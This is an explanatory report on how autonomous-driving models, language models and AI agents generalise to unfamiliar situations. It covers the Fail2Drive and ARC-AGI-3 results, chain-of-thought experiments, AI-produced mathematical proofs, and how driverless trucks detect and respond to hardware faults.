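In the most extreme scenario, a large wall stands across the road. In four cases out of five it shows a full-size picture of a road, and in the fifth it is plain brick. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the wall. The models scored around 100 on the same roads without the wall, but zero with it.

In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the road pictured on the wall and correctly identified a vehicle in the picture. In another, it changed lanes in response to the wall and crashed. TransFuser++ also failed, although its lidar can measure the distance to a wall whatever is printed on it. A harmonic mean of zero implies that the models also failed at the brick wall, so the deceptive picture can't fully explain the failures.

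In the second scenario, the road is fully blocked. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed, and hit it. PlanT 2.0 provides stronger evidence that correct detection is not enough, because it receives the true positions of objects and needs no cameras. Its harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, the largest fall of any model.

In the third case, Gerstenecker and colleagues removed parts of a familiar construction site. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33 to zero, while SimLingo's fell from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones but left the large warning sign, PlanT 2.0's fell from 100 to zero, although the remaining obstacle still blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a certain arrangement of cones, a clear example of shortcut learning. It also swerved for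 a single mailbox on the centre line, which was placed much as a cone would be but was not in its way. TransFuser++ is a weaker example because it already did badly at the complete site.

These individual results rest on few runs, and CARLA's results vary from run to run. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) reports that one scenario, repeated with identical settings, gave a driving score of 53.7 in some runs and 32.2 in others. Small differences between models on a single scenario therefore mean little, but a fall from 100 to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

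### Stopping, and whether the score rewards it

Bulat and colleagues also tested when models stop. They parked two cars on either side of a road and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car was 1.84 metres wide. At the four narrowest settings, which they classed as blocked, TransFuser++ stopped in all 12 runs and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive, a newer model, never stopped. TransFuser++ can therefore stop when two parked cars block the road, but it does not stop reliably for other blockages. This means Fail2Drive does not show that these models are unable to stop for a blocked road.

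The same test reveals a flaw in the driving score, which can be higher for a car that crashes than for one that stops. SimLingo hit the parked cars in all 12 blocked runs and averaged 52.2. The drivers that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6, because a car that stops doesn't complete the rest of the route. Fail2Drive partly avoids this problem by clearing its blocked roads after a minute, so a car that waits can still finish. The success rate is also a better measure here, since it counts a collision as a failure.

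Bulat and colleagues propose a different measure, which averages the share of passable situations that a model gets through without contact and the share of impassable ones where it stops or waits. A model that always stops scores 0.50. Across the narrowing gap and two sets of left turns through oncoming traffic, the best learned model, TFv6 (a successor to TransFuser++), scored 0.60. SimLingo scored 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26, both lower than a model that always stops.

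Further training can remove a model's ability to stop at obstacles. Bulat and colleagues took a warehouse robot's navigation model and trained it further on demonstrations from two kinds of narrowed aisle, then tested it on a third kind. Before this training, the robot got through the passable gaps cleanly in 11 of 35 attempts and stopped at the blocked ones in all 15. Afterwards, it got through the passable gaps in all 35 attempts but drove into the obstacle in all 15 blocked cases. A test with only passable gaps would have shown the improvement and missed the collisions.

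### The rule-based expert

The expert's success rate fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, but this doesn't show that hand-written rules handle novelty better than learned models do. The expert reads the true state of the simulator, so it can't mistake a printed road for a real one, and Gerstenecker and colleagues extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, which the learned models had not seen. Its main purpose is to check that a scenario is solvable.

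Like the expert, PlanT 2.0 receives true information about objects, yet its success rate fell by 31.8%. Accurate information alone therefore did not prevent the drop, and the expert's rules probably made much of the difference.

The same expert fails when its rules do not fit the situation. In another test by Bulat and colleagues, a vending machine stuck out between 0.49 and 0.68 metres into the lane, always leaving at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD, a learned model, passed it cleanly in 20. The expert's high score on Fail2Drive therefore shows that a driver with perfect information and suitable rules can solve the scenarios, but not that rules generalise to situations their authors had not considered.

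### Does language pretraining help?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is pretrained on images and text, then trained further to output driving actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two main designs. In an end-to-end VLA, one model interprets the scene and produces the action. In a dual-system design, a slower language model reasons about the scene and guides a faster planner. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier models, which map images directly to actions, are fragile in rare situations and can't reason through ambiguous ones.

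SimLingo, an end-to-end VLA, had the highest harmonic mean on Fail2Drive's familiar routes of any model that relied on sensors, but its success rate fell by 30.6% on unfamiliar ones, the largest drop among those models. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, its harmonic mean fell from 98.5 to 19.7 and it collided in 87% of cases. Its generated text often mentioned a car or cyclist to follow when there was none. SimLingo had learned to describe and follow the usual kinds of road user, and its pretraining did not stop it from misdescribing an unusual one.

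The comparison between SimLingo and TransFuser++ is evidence that pretraining doesn't guarantee generalisation, but it doesn't show whether pretraining helps. SimLingo uses one camera, TransFuser++ also uses lidar, and the two differ in many other ways. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require comparing two versions of the same model, one with pretraining and one without. SimLingo is also built on a small language model, with about a billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

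Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, examined the narrower question of whether SimLingo drives better when it generates text before acting. They ran it with and without text on Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of 220 routes. The text improved driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and had no clear effect on the rest. They then added a tiny network that reads SimLingo's internal state at each moment and switches text generation on or off. This raised the success rate on Bench2Drive from 67.3% to 76.2%.

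The gain on Fail2Drive's unseen routes was smaller, from 55% to 59%. Success on the familiar routes rose from 79.3% to 84.0%, so the relative drop from familiar to unseen routes shrank only from 30.6% to 29.8%. The method, published in June 2026, improved SimLingo's driving overall but did little to reduce its sensitivity to novelty.

Gao, Tan and colleagues reported larger gains in *SteerVLA* (February 2026), which splits driving between two models. One language model writes a detailed instruction based on the scene, such as to accelerate gently and move slightly left to avoid a construction site. A second model turns the instruction into a path. Gao and colleagues created training examples by having a commercial vision-language model describe recorded driving in similar detail. SteerVLA's driving score on Bench2Drive was 4.77 points higher than SimLingo's overall, and 8.04 points higher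 on 11 scenarios that Gao and colleagues classed as long-tail. Splitting the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of the overall gain, and the more detailed descriptions accounted for the other 1.90.

But these long-tail scenarios, which include accidents and construction zones, may appear in the training data even though they are rare on real roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues criticise Bench2Drive, among other benchmarks, for reusing training scenarios, and Gao and colleagues did not test SteerVLA on Fail2Drive. Their result is therefore evidence that SteerVLA handles difficult situations better, but much weaker evidence that it handles unseen ones better. SteerVLA also takes 2.51 seconds to produce an output, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 35 metres. The simulator can wait for the output, which is not possible in real traffic. Gao and colleagues had not tried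 to make SteerVLA faster.

Some of the best later results on Fail2Drive came from models without a language component. Ling and colleagues list BridgeDrive at 95.0% on familiar routes and 75.0% on unseen ones, and TFv6 at 93.3% and 70.7%. BridgeDrive's 75.0% is well above the 61.1% that TransFuser++ achieved in the original study, but its relative drop from familiar to unseen routes, 21.1%, is close to the original average. Models have become more reliable in unseen situations mainly by getting better at driving in general.

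### Adding checks around the driving model

Two systems from late 2026 leave the driving model unchanged and add other software around it. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes one that uses a separate detector and a set of rules to check each path the driving model proposes. If no path passes, a general-purpose vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or going round the obstacle. The rules check that manoeuvre too, and the car brakes if none passes after three attempts.

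This raised the success rate on the unseen routes from 52.7% to 81.0% for the driving model SparseDriveV2, and from 75.0% to 85.3% for BridgeDrive. It also narrowed the gap between familiar and unseen routes. SparseDriveV2's success rate had been about 29% lower, in relative terms, on unseen routes, and this difference shrank to about 5%. In one example, the car stopped in front of a wall with a picture of a road printed on it and drove on once the wall was gone.

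It is less clear how much of this came from the language model's general knowledge. Averaged over familiar and unseen routes, SparseDriveV2 alone succeeded 63.4% of the time. Adding rule checks and better detection, with braking as the only response, raised this to 74.0%. Choosing recovery manoeuvres at random gave 73.0%, and using the language model to choose them gave 77.0%. The full system, which also adjusts each manoeuvre and gives the language model the reason its last choice failed the rule checks, reached 83.4%.

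The language model also helps check detections, so it may contribute more than these steps suggest. But the developers trained extra detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles for the Fail2Drive tests, and these may account for part of the gain. Each call to the language model takes seconds, which matters more when a car is approaching an animal at speed than when it has already stopped at a blocked road.

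The other system, described in *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), combines a driving model with hand-designed skills for tasks such as passing an obstacle or merging into traffic. A small vision-language model proposes which task the situation calls for. Huang and colleagues developed the skills on other CARLA routes and then tested them on Fail2Drive without changes. SimLingo's success rate, averaged over familiar and unseen routes, rose from 67.2% to 80.0%, and that of another driving model, AutoMoT, from 64.0% to 82.0%.

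They then used AI coding agents to study the system's runs on Fail2Drive and revise the skills. With the revised system, SimLingo's success rate rose to 92.0% and BridgeDrive's reached 96.5%. No model's learned values changed, but the code had been revised using Fail2Drive's scenarios, so they were no longer unseen for the system as a whole. Huang and colleagues kept some routes out of this process, and AutoMoT's driving score on those rose from 79.5 to 91.8. Since those routes came from the same benchmark, they probably resembled the ones that guided the revision. The earlier figures of 80.0% and 82.0% therefore better indicate how the system performs without such preparation, although half of the routes behind them were familiar.

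## Experiments on language models and image models

Researchers can control what image models and small language models learn from, either by deleting chosen examples or by generating the whole training set themselves. They can therefore test generalisation more strictly than they can with driving systems, because driving companies keep their data private. Outsiders cannot control the training data of the largest commercial models, so researchers test those models on puzzles that the developers have not seen and mathematical problems that nobody had solved.

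### Image models and web-sized data

Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many image classifiers on familiar test photographs and on newly collected ones. Accuracy usually fell on the new photographs, but the models that did best on one set tended to do best on the other. D'Amour and colleagues found that a network's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted its score on distorted ones, but they compared copies of a single network whose ordinary scores were almost identical, which left little to predict from. Ordinary scores therefore help to tell strong models from weak ones, but not to rank models that score about the same.

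CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images, lost much less accuracy on unusual images than earlier classifiers. Fang and colleagues (2022) traced this mainly to the diversity of its training images. The test images may therefore not have been unusual for CLIP, since a web collection already contains many drawings and odd photographs.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes retraining CLIP after deleting images that resembled the test sets. The training images came from a public collection of 400 million captioned images, or about 200 million without duplicates. Deleting the images most similar to a test set hurt accuracy more than deleting dissimilar or random ones, and it hurt CLIP more than it hurt a small network trained on ImageNet. But when the researchers deleted only enough images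 to make CLIP's training set no more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's training set is, CLIP still did well overall, despite losing accuracy on some of the six test sets.

Similar examples therefore explain only part of CLIP's success. The reduced collection almost certainly still contained drawings of other things, so the experiment doesn't show how CLIP would handle drawings if it had never been trained on any.

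### Language models trained on a known distribution

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, removed this uncertainty by generating all the training data. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their problems use strings of letters and two operations. f₁ shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and f₂ moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. A typical problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the string after each.

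In one test, the training problems applied the operations f₁ then f₁, f₁ then f₂, or f₂ then f₁. The model had therefore practised f₂ as both a first and a second step, but never twice in a row. It solved 100% of problems that used the familiar pairs and 0.01% of those that used f₂ twice. When the test included an operation absent from training, it solved none.

For the missing pair, the model's reasoning steps were always correct but its final answers were almost always wrong. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on f₁ then f₂ and tested it on f₂ then f₁, all of its answers were correct but all of its reasoning was wrong. The model had applied the operations in the order it learned, and its answers were still correct because the two operations give the same result in either order. Neither a correct answer nor a plausible chain of steps was reliable evidence that the model had carried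 out the task.

Changes in length caused failures too. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters until the length matched the training examples. Models trained only on problems with a certain number of steps failed on problems with a different number. Small changes in wording also hurt performance, and inserting a meaningless token hurt it more than deleting or replacing one.

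Once Zhao and colleagues had identified the gaps, the model quickly learned the missing kind of problem from further training in which it made up only about 0.015% of the examples. This is encouraging for developers who have identified a gap, but it doesn't help with situations nobody has thought of.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 62,000 to 3 billion adjustable values. They found similar trends after further training two public models, one with 8 billion and one with 14 billion. Size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failures, at least within that range, though a common objection to such experiments is that the models are tiny.

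The narrow training data is a more serious problem. Training on only three two-step procedures does little to make a model learn the steps as reusable parts, whereas a commercial model has learned from a huge variety of multi-step tasks. The two public models had broad pretraining, but narrow further training can suppress abilities a model already has, as happened with the warehouse robot that stopped braking for blocked aisles.

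Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the test error. The bound includes the term 2BΔ, where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how far the test distribution differs from the training distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the test consists entirely of a pair that never occurs in training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't rule out any result. The evidence for fragility therefore comes from the experiments.

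### When known steps combine

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They consider a model that has trained on single steps but never on the complete task. The intuition is simple. If a model errs on at most 1% of inputs at each of ten steps, the whole chain can fail at most 10% of the time, because a wrong final answer requires at least one wrong step. Their theorem makes a similar claim about the average loss, the measure of error used in training:

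R(task) ≤ C · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

R(task) is the loss on the complete task, R₁ to R_T are the losses on the T separate steps, and C depends on how much text the model writes per step but not on the number of steps. Errors may still add up over a long chain. In experiments with symbolic tasks and school mathematics, models that wrote out their steps generalized from short training problems to longer ones and to new combinations. On the symbolic tasks, models that gave only the answer did not learn how the steps fit together.

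The theorem requires each step to resemble the steps in training and the model's written record to contain everything the next step needs. These requirements probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhao and colleagues. Their models received the full instruction along with the current string, so the second f₂ appeared in a new context. Liang and colleagues also show that the ceiling rises by an additional term for every step whose inputs differ from those in training. A mechanical failure can cause such differences in several steps of a truck's emergency stop.

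Other experiments tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills that it has practised only separately. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) reports results for models with known pretraining data. Reinforcement learning did not produce the combined skill when pretraining contained only single operations. When 2.5% of the pretraining data showed the combination, the models solved 75% of the combined problems exactly.

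*Select and Improve* (2026) found similar results. After reinforcement learning, a model that had seen two-part problems improved on problems with three to five parts, while one that had learned only the separate skills did not. The paper acknowledges an earlier study in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine skills, so whether models must first see combined problems may depend on the task. But *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), which used tasks such as searching and updating data structures, also found that practice on separate skills was not enough.

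Larger models with ordinary pretraining start with higher scores. *Composition-RL* (2026) gives results for models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on problems that chain three questions together. Without reinforcement learning on chained problems, the models solved between 40% and 70%. Training on two-question chains raised this to between 69% and 80%. Their pretraining data presumably contained many multi-part problems, which would explain why they did not start near zero.

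The same weakness can be severe in models that control robots. *Unleashing More Actions via Action Compositional Training for VLA Models* (2026) describes a robot model that succeeded on 97% to 99% of familiar tasks but on only 2% and 16% of two sets of new tasks that combined skills it had already learned. Adding artificial demonstrations of combined skills raised success to 86% and 91%. A method that altered the model's internal state while it ran, with no new training data, reached 81% and 85%. So the model already had most of the necessary skills but rarely combined them without help.

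### Puzzles built to be new

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-2, a few examples show how one coloured grid turns into another, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. The system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, and must discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, keeps some of the games hidden so nobody can memorise them.

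This test is closer to a dynamics shift than most tests of language models are, because the system can learn how the game responds only by acting. Its score depends on how many actions it needs. A score of 100% means that it finished every level of every game in no more actions than the median for people who completed that level.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly during 2026. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, put the best verified score at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held the record. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results and costs of a later OpenAI model, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports newer models' scores as of December.

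| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, for about $26,000 | 99.9%, for about $19,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's features also preserve its hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With these features, one version of GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

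AI systems also score much higher on ARC-AGI-2 than they used to, even at low cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and Faisal also lists a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

Another competition entry, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), can learn a new game without changing its underlying model. The software tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files it can consult later. It scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours.

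These results are strong evidence that AI systems can work out unfamiliar rules, but weaker evidence that they can handle unfamiliar kinds of task, because developers know the format and can train on the public games or similar ones. ARC Prize (2025) found signs of such training with an earlier version of the test, when a model used the correct colour codes in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned them. The games also have fixed rules and change only when the player moves. ARC Prize says that the test does not represent the complexity of the real world.

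Success on the ARC-AGI-3 games doesn't guarantee reliability on other tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports user complaints that the model, despite its perfect score, interrupted long tasks with strange questions and repeated steps in loops.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Mathematics offers better evidence of novelty, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic published a solution by its model Claude to the invariant subspace problem. Hilbert spaces extend the lengths and angles of ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. A bounded linear operator moves the points of such a space while preserving sums and multiples, and it increases no point's distance from zero by more than a fixed factor. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator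 on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace into itself, apart from the one that contains only zero. Claude constructed an operator with no such subspace.

An audit of this result by Go Check Yourself (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checked version, which three separate checking programs accepted. The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the broader class of Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

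By the end of November 2026, Claude had also produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open for more than 160 years. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof is 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean and that six checkers accepted it.

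Such results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems only memorise. They support the premise that a model can combine familiar parts in new ways, since the definitions, many of the techniques and the Banach-space counterexamples were in the published literature. For less famous problems, someone must first check that the answer is new. Novaknown notes that of 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and tracked by Terence Tao, 14 turned out to be in earlier papers.

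Ability in mathematics did not automatically carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, yet still scored poorly on the games. Its score tripled after OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With these settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the standard setup. Much of the failure therefore came from the way the test handled the model's memory, and developers who build products around a model need to get such details right to make full use of its abilities.

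### Many attempts or one

A system that works on a proof can try repeatedly and discard its failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 1% chance per attempt, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the correct one, which a proof checker can do. A wrong proof wastes computing time but harms nobody. A truck that loses drive at 100 km/h covers about 28 metres every second and can't return to the start of the manoeuvre to try again, so the relevant figure is the 1% chance for a single attempt.

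Published scores sometimes benefit from repeated attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested small models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training on puzzles with three or four numbers, a model solved nearly 70% of those with five and about 40% of those with six, but it had 32 attempts at each. If all the five-number puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, a success rate of less than 4% per attempt would be enough to reach 70%. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games partly by using a second model to rerun games that had scored below 80 and keeping the better result.

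Vehicles can do some checking before they act, as AutoAgent0 does with its rules, and a stopped car may be able to reverse a short way and try again. A car moving at speed has little time to do either.

Checks on driving plans are also less dependable than checks on mathematical proofs. A proof checker applies the same rules every time, and its main weakness is that someone may give it the wrong statement to check. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. A check on a driving plan depends on predictions of how the vehicle and other road users will move. If a truck's transmission has failed but the software still assumes it works, the software may approve a plan to accelerate out of danger that the truck can no longer carry out. Developers can search for good responses to such failures in advance, with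 as many attempts as they like, but only for failures they have thought to include.

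## Tests with deliberately broken hardware

Companies that build driverless trucks prepare for hardware failures by causing some deliberately. They have punctured tyres, cut cables and blocked sensor data, in some cases on public highways. None appears to have published a test with a failed transmission. The best way to judge that case is to work out how the systems the companies describe would respond, then consider how far the results of their other tests apply to it.

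### What a failed transmission does

A diesel engine works well only within a narrow range of speeds, so a heavy truck needs a gearbox with many gears, often 12, and a clutch to disconnect the engine during gear changes. An electric motor works over a much wider range, so electric robotaxis usually have a single fixed gear. They have fewer parts that can fail than diesel trucks do, but they can still lose power to the wheels.

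| Failure | Heavy truck with many gears | Electric car with one fixed gear |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of drive | The engine runs, but no force reaches the wheels | The motor, battery or power electronics stop working; a second motor may still drive the car |
| Stuck in one gear | The truck keeps moving, but only within that gear's range of speeds | Cannot happen |
| Sudden deceleration | The gearbox seizes or engages too low a gear, and the driven wheels slow sharply | An electrical fault can make the motor act as a brake |
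| No reverse | The truck can't back away from an obstacle | Unlikely on its own, because the same motor drives the car both ways |
| No park | Usually minor, because powerful springs apply the parking brake when air pressure drops | The car has to rely on its parking brake |

Loss of drive is one of the milder failures, since the truck can still steer and brake. On a conventional truck, the engine powers the steering pump and the air-brake compressor, so both keep working while the engine runs. If a gearbox fault stalls the engine, the truck loses its normal steering assistance and has only the air left in its brake tanks. A gearbox that seizes at speed is even more dangerous, because the trailer can push the slowing tractor sideways.

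### From the first symptom to a stop

The system first has to detect that something is wrong. Suppose a 36-tonne truck is travelling at 100 km/h on a flat road and its software commands 300 kilowatts, about 400 horsepower. That much power would accelerate the truck at 0.30 m/s² if there were no resistance, but air and tyre resistance reduce this by roughly 0.14. The truck should therefore gain speed at 0.16 m/s², but if the transmission delivers no drive, it slows at 0.14 m/s² instead.

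Sensors can easily measure this difference, but it does not prove that the transmission has failed. A 3% climb also reduces acceleration by 0.29 m/s², so software that compared only the command with the truck's motion could report a failed transmission when the truck is only climbing a hill. The software has to allow for the slope or use more direct evidence, such as the speeds of the gearbox's input and output shafts. Truck gearboxes commonly measure both speeds, and their ratio should match the selected gear on any slope.

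Checks like these are hand-written rules, and a truck runs many of them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Develops Failsafe to Guide Autonomous Trucks Out of Traffic* (2022) reports that Kodiak's software checked more than 1,000 safety-critical components and processes, including the engine, oil levels and tyre pressure, ten times a second. At 65 mph, a truck travels about three metres between checks. Aurora describes its fault management system, which monitors the truck's health, as keeping a virtual checklist, and a failed item counts as a fault.

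According to Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022), the system next works out how severe the fault is and how it affects the truck's ability to drive safely. If the transmission dies, the exact broken part matters for the repair but hardly matters for the next 30 seconds of driving, so the useful diagnosis is that the truck can steer and brake but can't accelerate.

Aurora's engineers also set the truck's response to each failure in advance, based on written safety requirements. The truck may continue at a lower speed, pull over or, for the most urgent faults, stop immediately. Where possible, it leaves the highway and stops at a preferred location on a frontage road. Torc, another developer of driverless trucks, also prefers its trucks to stop at a truck stop or on an exit ramp rather than on the highway shoulder, unless a fault requires them to stop sooner.

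A truck without drive may not get that far. The distance it can coast before stopping is

d = (m / 2k) · ln(1 + kv² / F)

where m is the truck's mass, v its speed, kv² the air resistance and F the combined drag of the tyres and any slope. With typical values for a 36-tonne truck at 100 km/h, d is about 4.2 km on a flat road and 1 km on a 3% climb. But the truck becomes a hazard to faster traffic long before it stops. Its speed falls below 60 km/h after about 2.3 km on the flat, and after only 600 metres on the climb, which takes less than half a minute. Driving to the next exit may therefore be a sensible response to a failed sensor and a bad one to a dead transmission.

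The truck uses its learned models mostly during the manoeuvre itself. Aurora's perception software uses deep learning to find the surrounding vehicles, and its partly learned motion planner plots a path to the stopping place. Changing lanes and stopping on a shoulder are familiar tasks, but less so when the truck is steadily losing speed. The planner needs information about the fault, or it may choose a gap in traffic that the truck can no longer reach.

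Muzaffar (2023), in *Capability spotlight*, describes how an Aurora truck recovers from a fault. While responding, the truck contacts a specialist in the company's command centre, who receives a description of the fault and live sensor feeds. If the specialist can fix the problem remotely once the truck has stopped, the truck checks itself and merges back into traffic. If not, a roadside team comes out. A dead gearbox would almost certainly need the roadside team, and probably a tow.

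A disabled driverless truck is a hazard while it waits for help. FreightWaves' *Nobody Is Asking the Hard Questions* describes a hypothetical driverless truck on a dark interstate at 2 a.m., 45 minutes from the nearest support vehicle. US rules require a driver to set out warning triangles behind a disabled truck, and neither the truck nor a remote specialist can do that. Aurora's trucks have flashing amber lights for this situation. The lights make the truck more visible but, unlike triangles, don't warn approaching drivers further up the road.

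### Backups, and the parts that have none

The plan above depends on steering and brakes that still work. Aurora lists backups for steering, braking, power management, motion management, energy storage, communication and computing. According to Understanding AI, each Aurora truck has two computers behind the driver's seat, with separate power and network connections, so that either can take over from the other. Kodiak's trucks have redundant steering and power and, according to The Robot Report, three brake actuators that all work at once. A separate safety computer can stop a Kodiak truck without the main computer.

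None of these lists includes a second engine or gearbox. Either would be heavy and expensive, and a truck doesn't need one to reach the roadside and stop safely. The backups only have to get it that far, even if it can't finish the delivery.

If a truck with a dead transmission reaches the shoulder, it is therefore mostly because engineers anticipated the failure. The learned models track traffic, change lanes and stop the truck much as they do on an ordinary day. Hand-written software supplies the information that the truck can no longer accelerate, which their training data lacked.

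### What the companies broke

Kodiak demonstrated its safety computer on a public highway in May 2022. The Drive's *This Driverless Semi-Truck Parks Itself If Systems Fail* describes a truck travelling at 65 mph in the right-hand lane when someone in the cab, who was not at the wheel, cut a cable linking the truck to its main computer. The safety computer detected the lost connection and steered the truck to the side of the road. The test shows that the truck can stop without its main computer, but the failure was easy to detect and the truck was already in the lane next to the shoulder.

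Aurora began similar tests on Texas highways in June 2022. One of two operators on board cut off the data from the front centre lidar. The system detected the missing data, classified the loss as a critical risk, turned on the hazard lights and slowed the truck down. It then searched for a wide enough shoulder and parked there. Aurora said in July 2022 that its trucks were completing dozens of these tests a day, which is a much stronger record than a single demonstration. But the trucks were mechanically sound, so they responded to commands as usual.

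Kodiak's tyre tests later that year are the best-documented case in which the truck's response did change. A tractor steers with its two front tyres, one on each side. If one bursts, the truck can pull hard to one side, and there is no neighbouring tyre to take the load, as there is at the back. Wendel describes the company's preparation in *Tire blowouts*. Engineers first measured how well the controller steered at different tyre pressures and used the results to improve it. They then drove with a completely flat tyre flopping off its rim. Finally, they sent a tractor and trailer over a spike that burst the left steering tyre.

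On the first of these runs, the truck stayed within six inches of the centre of its lane and stopped 3.1 inches from it. Kodiak repeated the test, and Trucking Dive reports a series of eight at about 35 mph, but the published deviations are for the first run only. The result may not hold at highway speeds, since a truck at 65 mph has about 3.4 times as much kinetic energy as one at 35 mph. Kodiak had the truck stop in its lane, partly to protect the track from the bare metal rim, but on a highway it would have to reach the shoulder. Wendel writes that the system handles blowouts better than the average human driver, but gives no results from human drivers on the same test.

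The preparation also affects what the tests show about generalisation. Robotics 24/7's *Kodiak Robotics Demonstrates How Its Autonomous Trucks Respond to Blown-Out Tires* credits the system with identifying and adapting to the new vehicle dynamics. This could mean that the controller worked out the truck's new behaviour as it drove, or that it detected the burst and corrected for it with settings that engineers had already tuned. Wendel's account indicates that prior tuning explains at least part of the result, although a sudden blowout was still harder than driving on a tyre that was already flat.

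*Prioritizing Safety* (Beuse, 2024) describes Aurora's March 2024 blowout test on a track in Pittsburgh, in which a truck with nobody on board detected a burst tyre, moved to the shoulder and stopped. It gives no speed, deviation or number of runs, so the test is harder to assess than Kodiak's.

More recent announcements contain less about mechanical damage. Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025) reports that the company ran trucks with no one on board at its Phoenix test track in October 2025. The trucks had a fault monitoring system and backups for steering, braking, power distribution and computing, but the announcement does not describe breaking anything to test these systems.

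One informative case comes from real damage on the road. Aurora's *Detecting and responding to a sideswipe* describes a car that veered into the side of a self-driving truck's trailer at more than 65 mph between Fort Worth and El Paso. The software recognised the collision at once, but the operator on board took control, slowed down and pulled over. Aurora says a truck without an operator would do this by itself, which may well be true, but this incident did not test it.

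Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. The main outside check is the consultancy Edge Case's review of Aurora's safety case, the company's structured argument that its trucks are safe enough. According to a June 2026 press release on Business Wire, Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument and chose for itself which claims to evaluate in detail. Evaluating a well-chosen sample of claims can expose weak evidence, but it can't confirm how the trucks respond to every fault on a long checklist.

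### Failures nobody listed, and several at once

A fault management system has predetermined responses only for faults that someone has defined. Engineers can define a fault by its effect, however, and many causes share the same few effects. A sheared shaft, a jammed clutch and a contaminated fuel line can all leave a truck unable to accelerate. Software that checks whether the truck accelerates as it should can catch all three, even if engineers never thought of the fuel line. The same applies to steering and braking. Such checks let the system respond to many failures its developers didn't imagine, without any learned model having to generalise.

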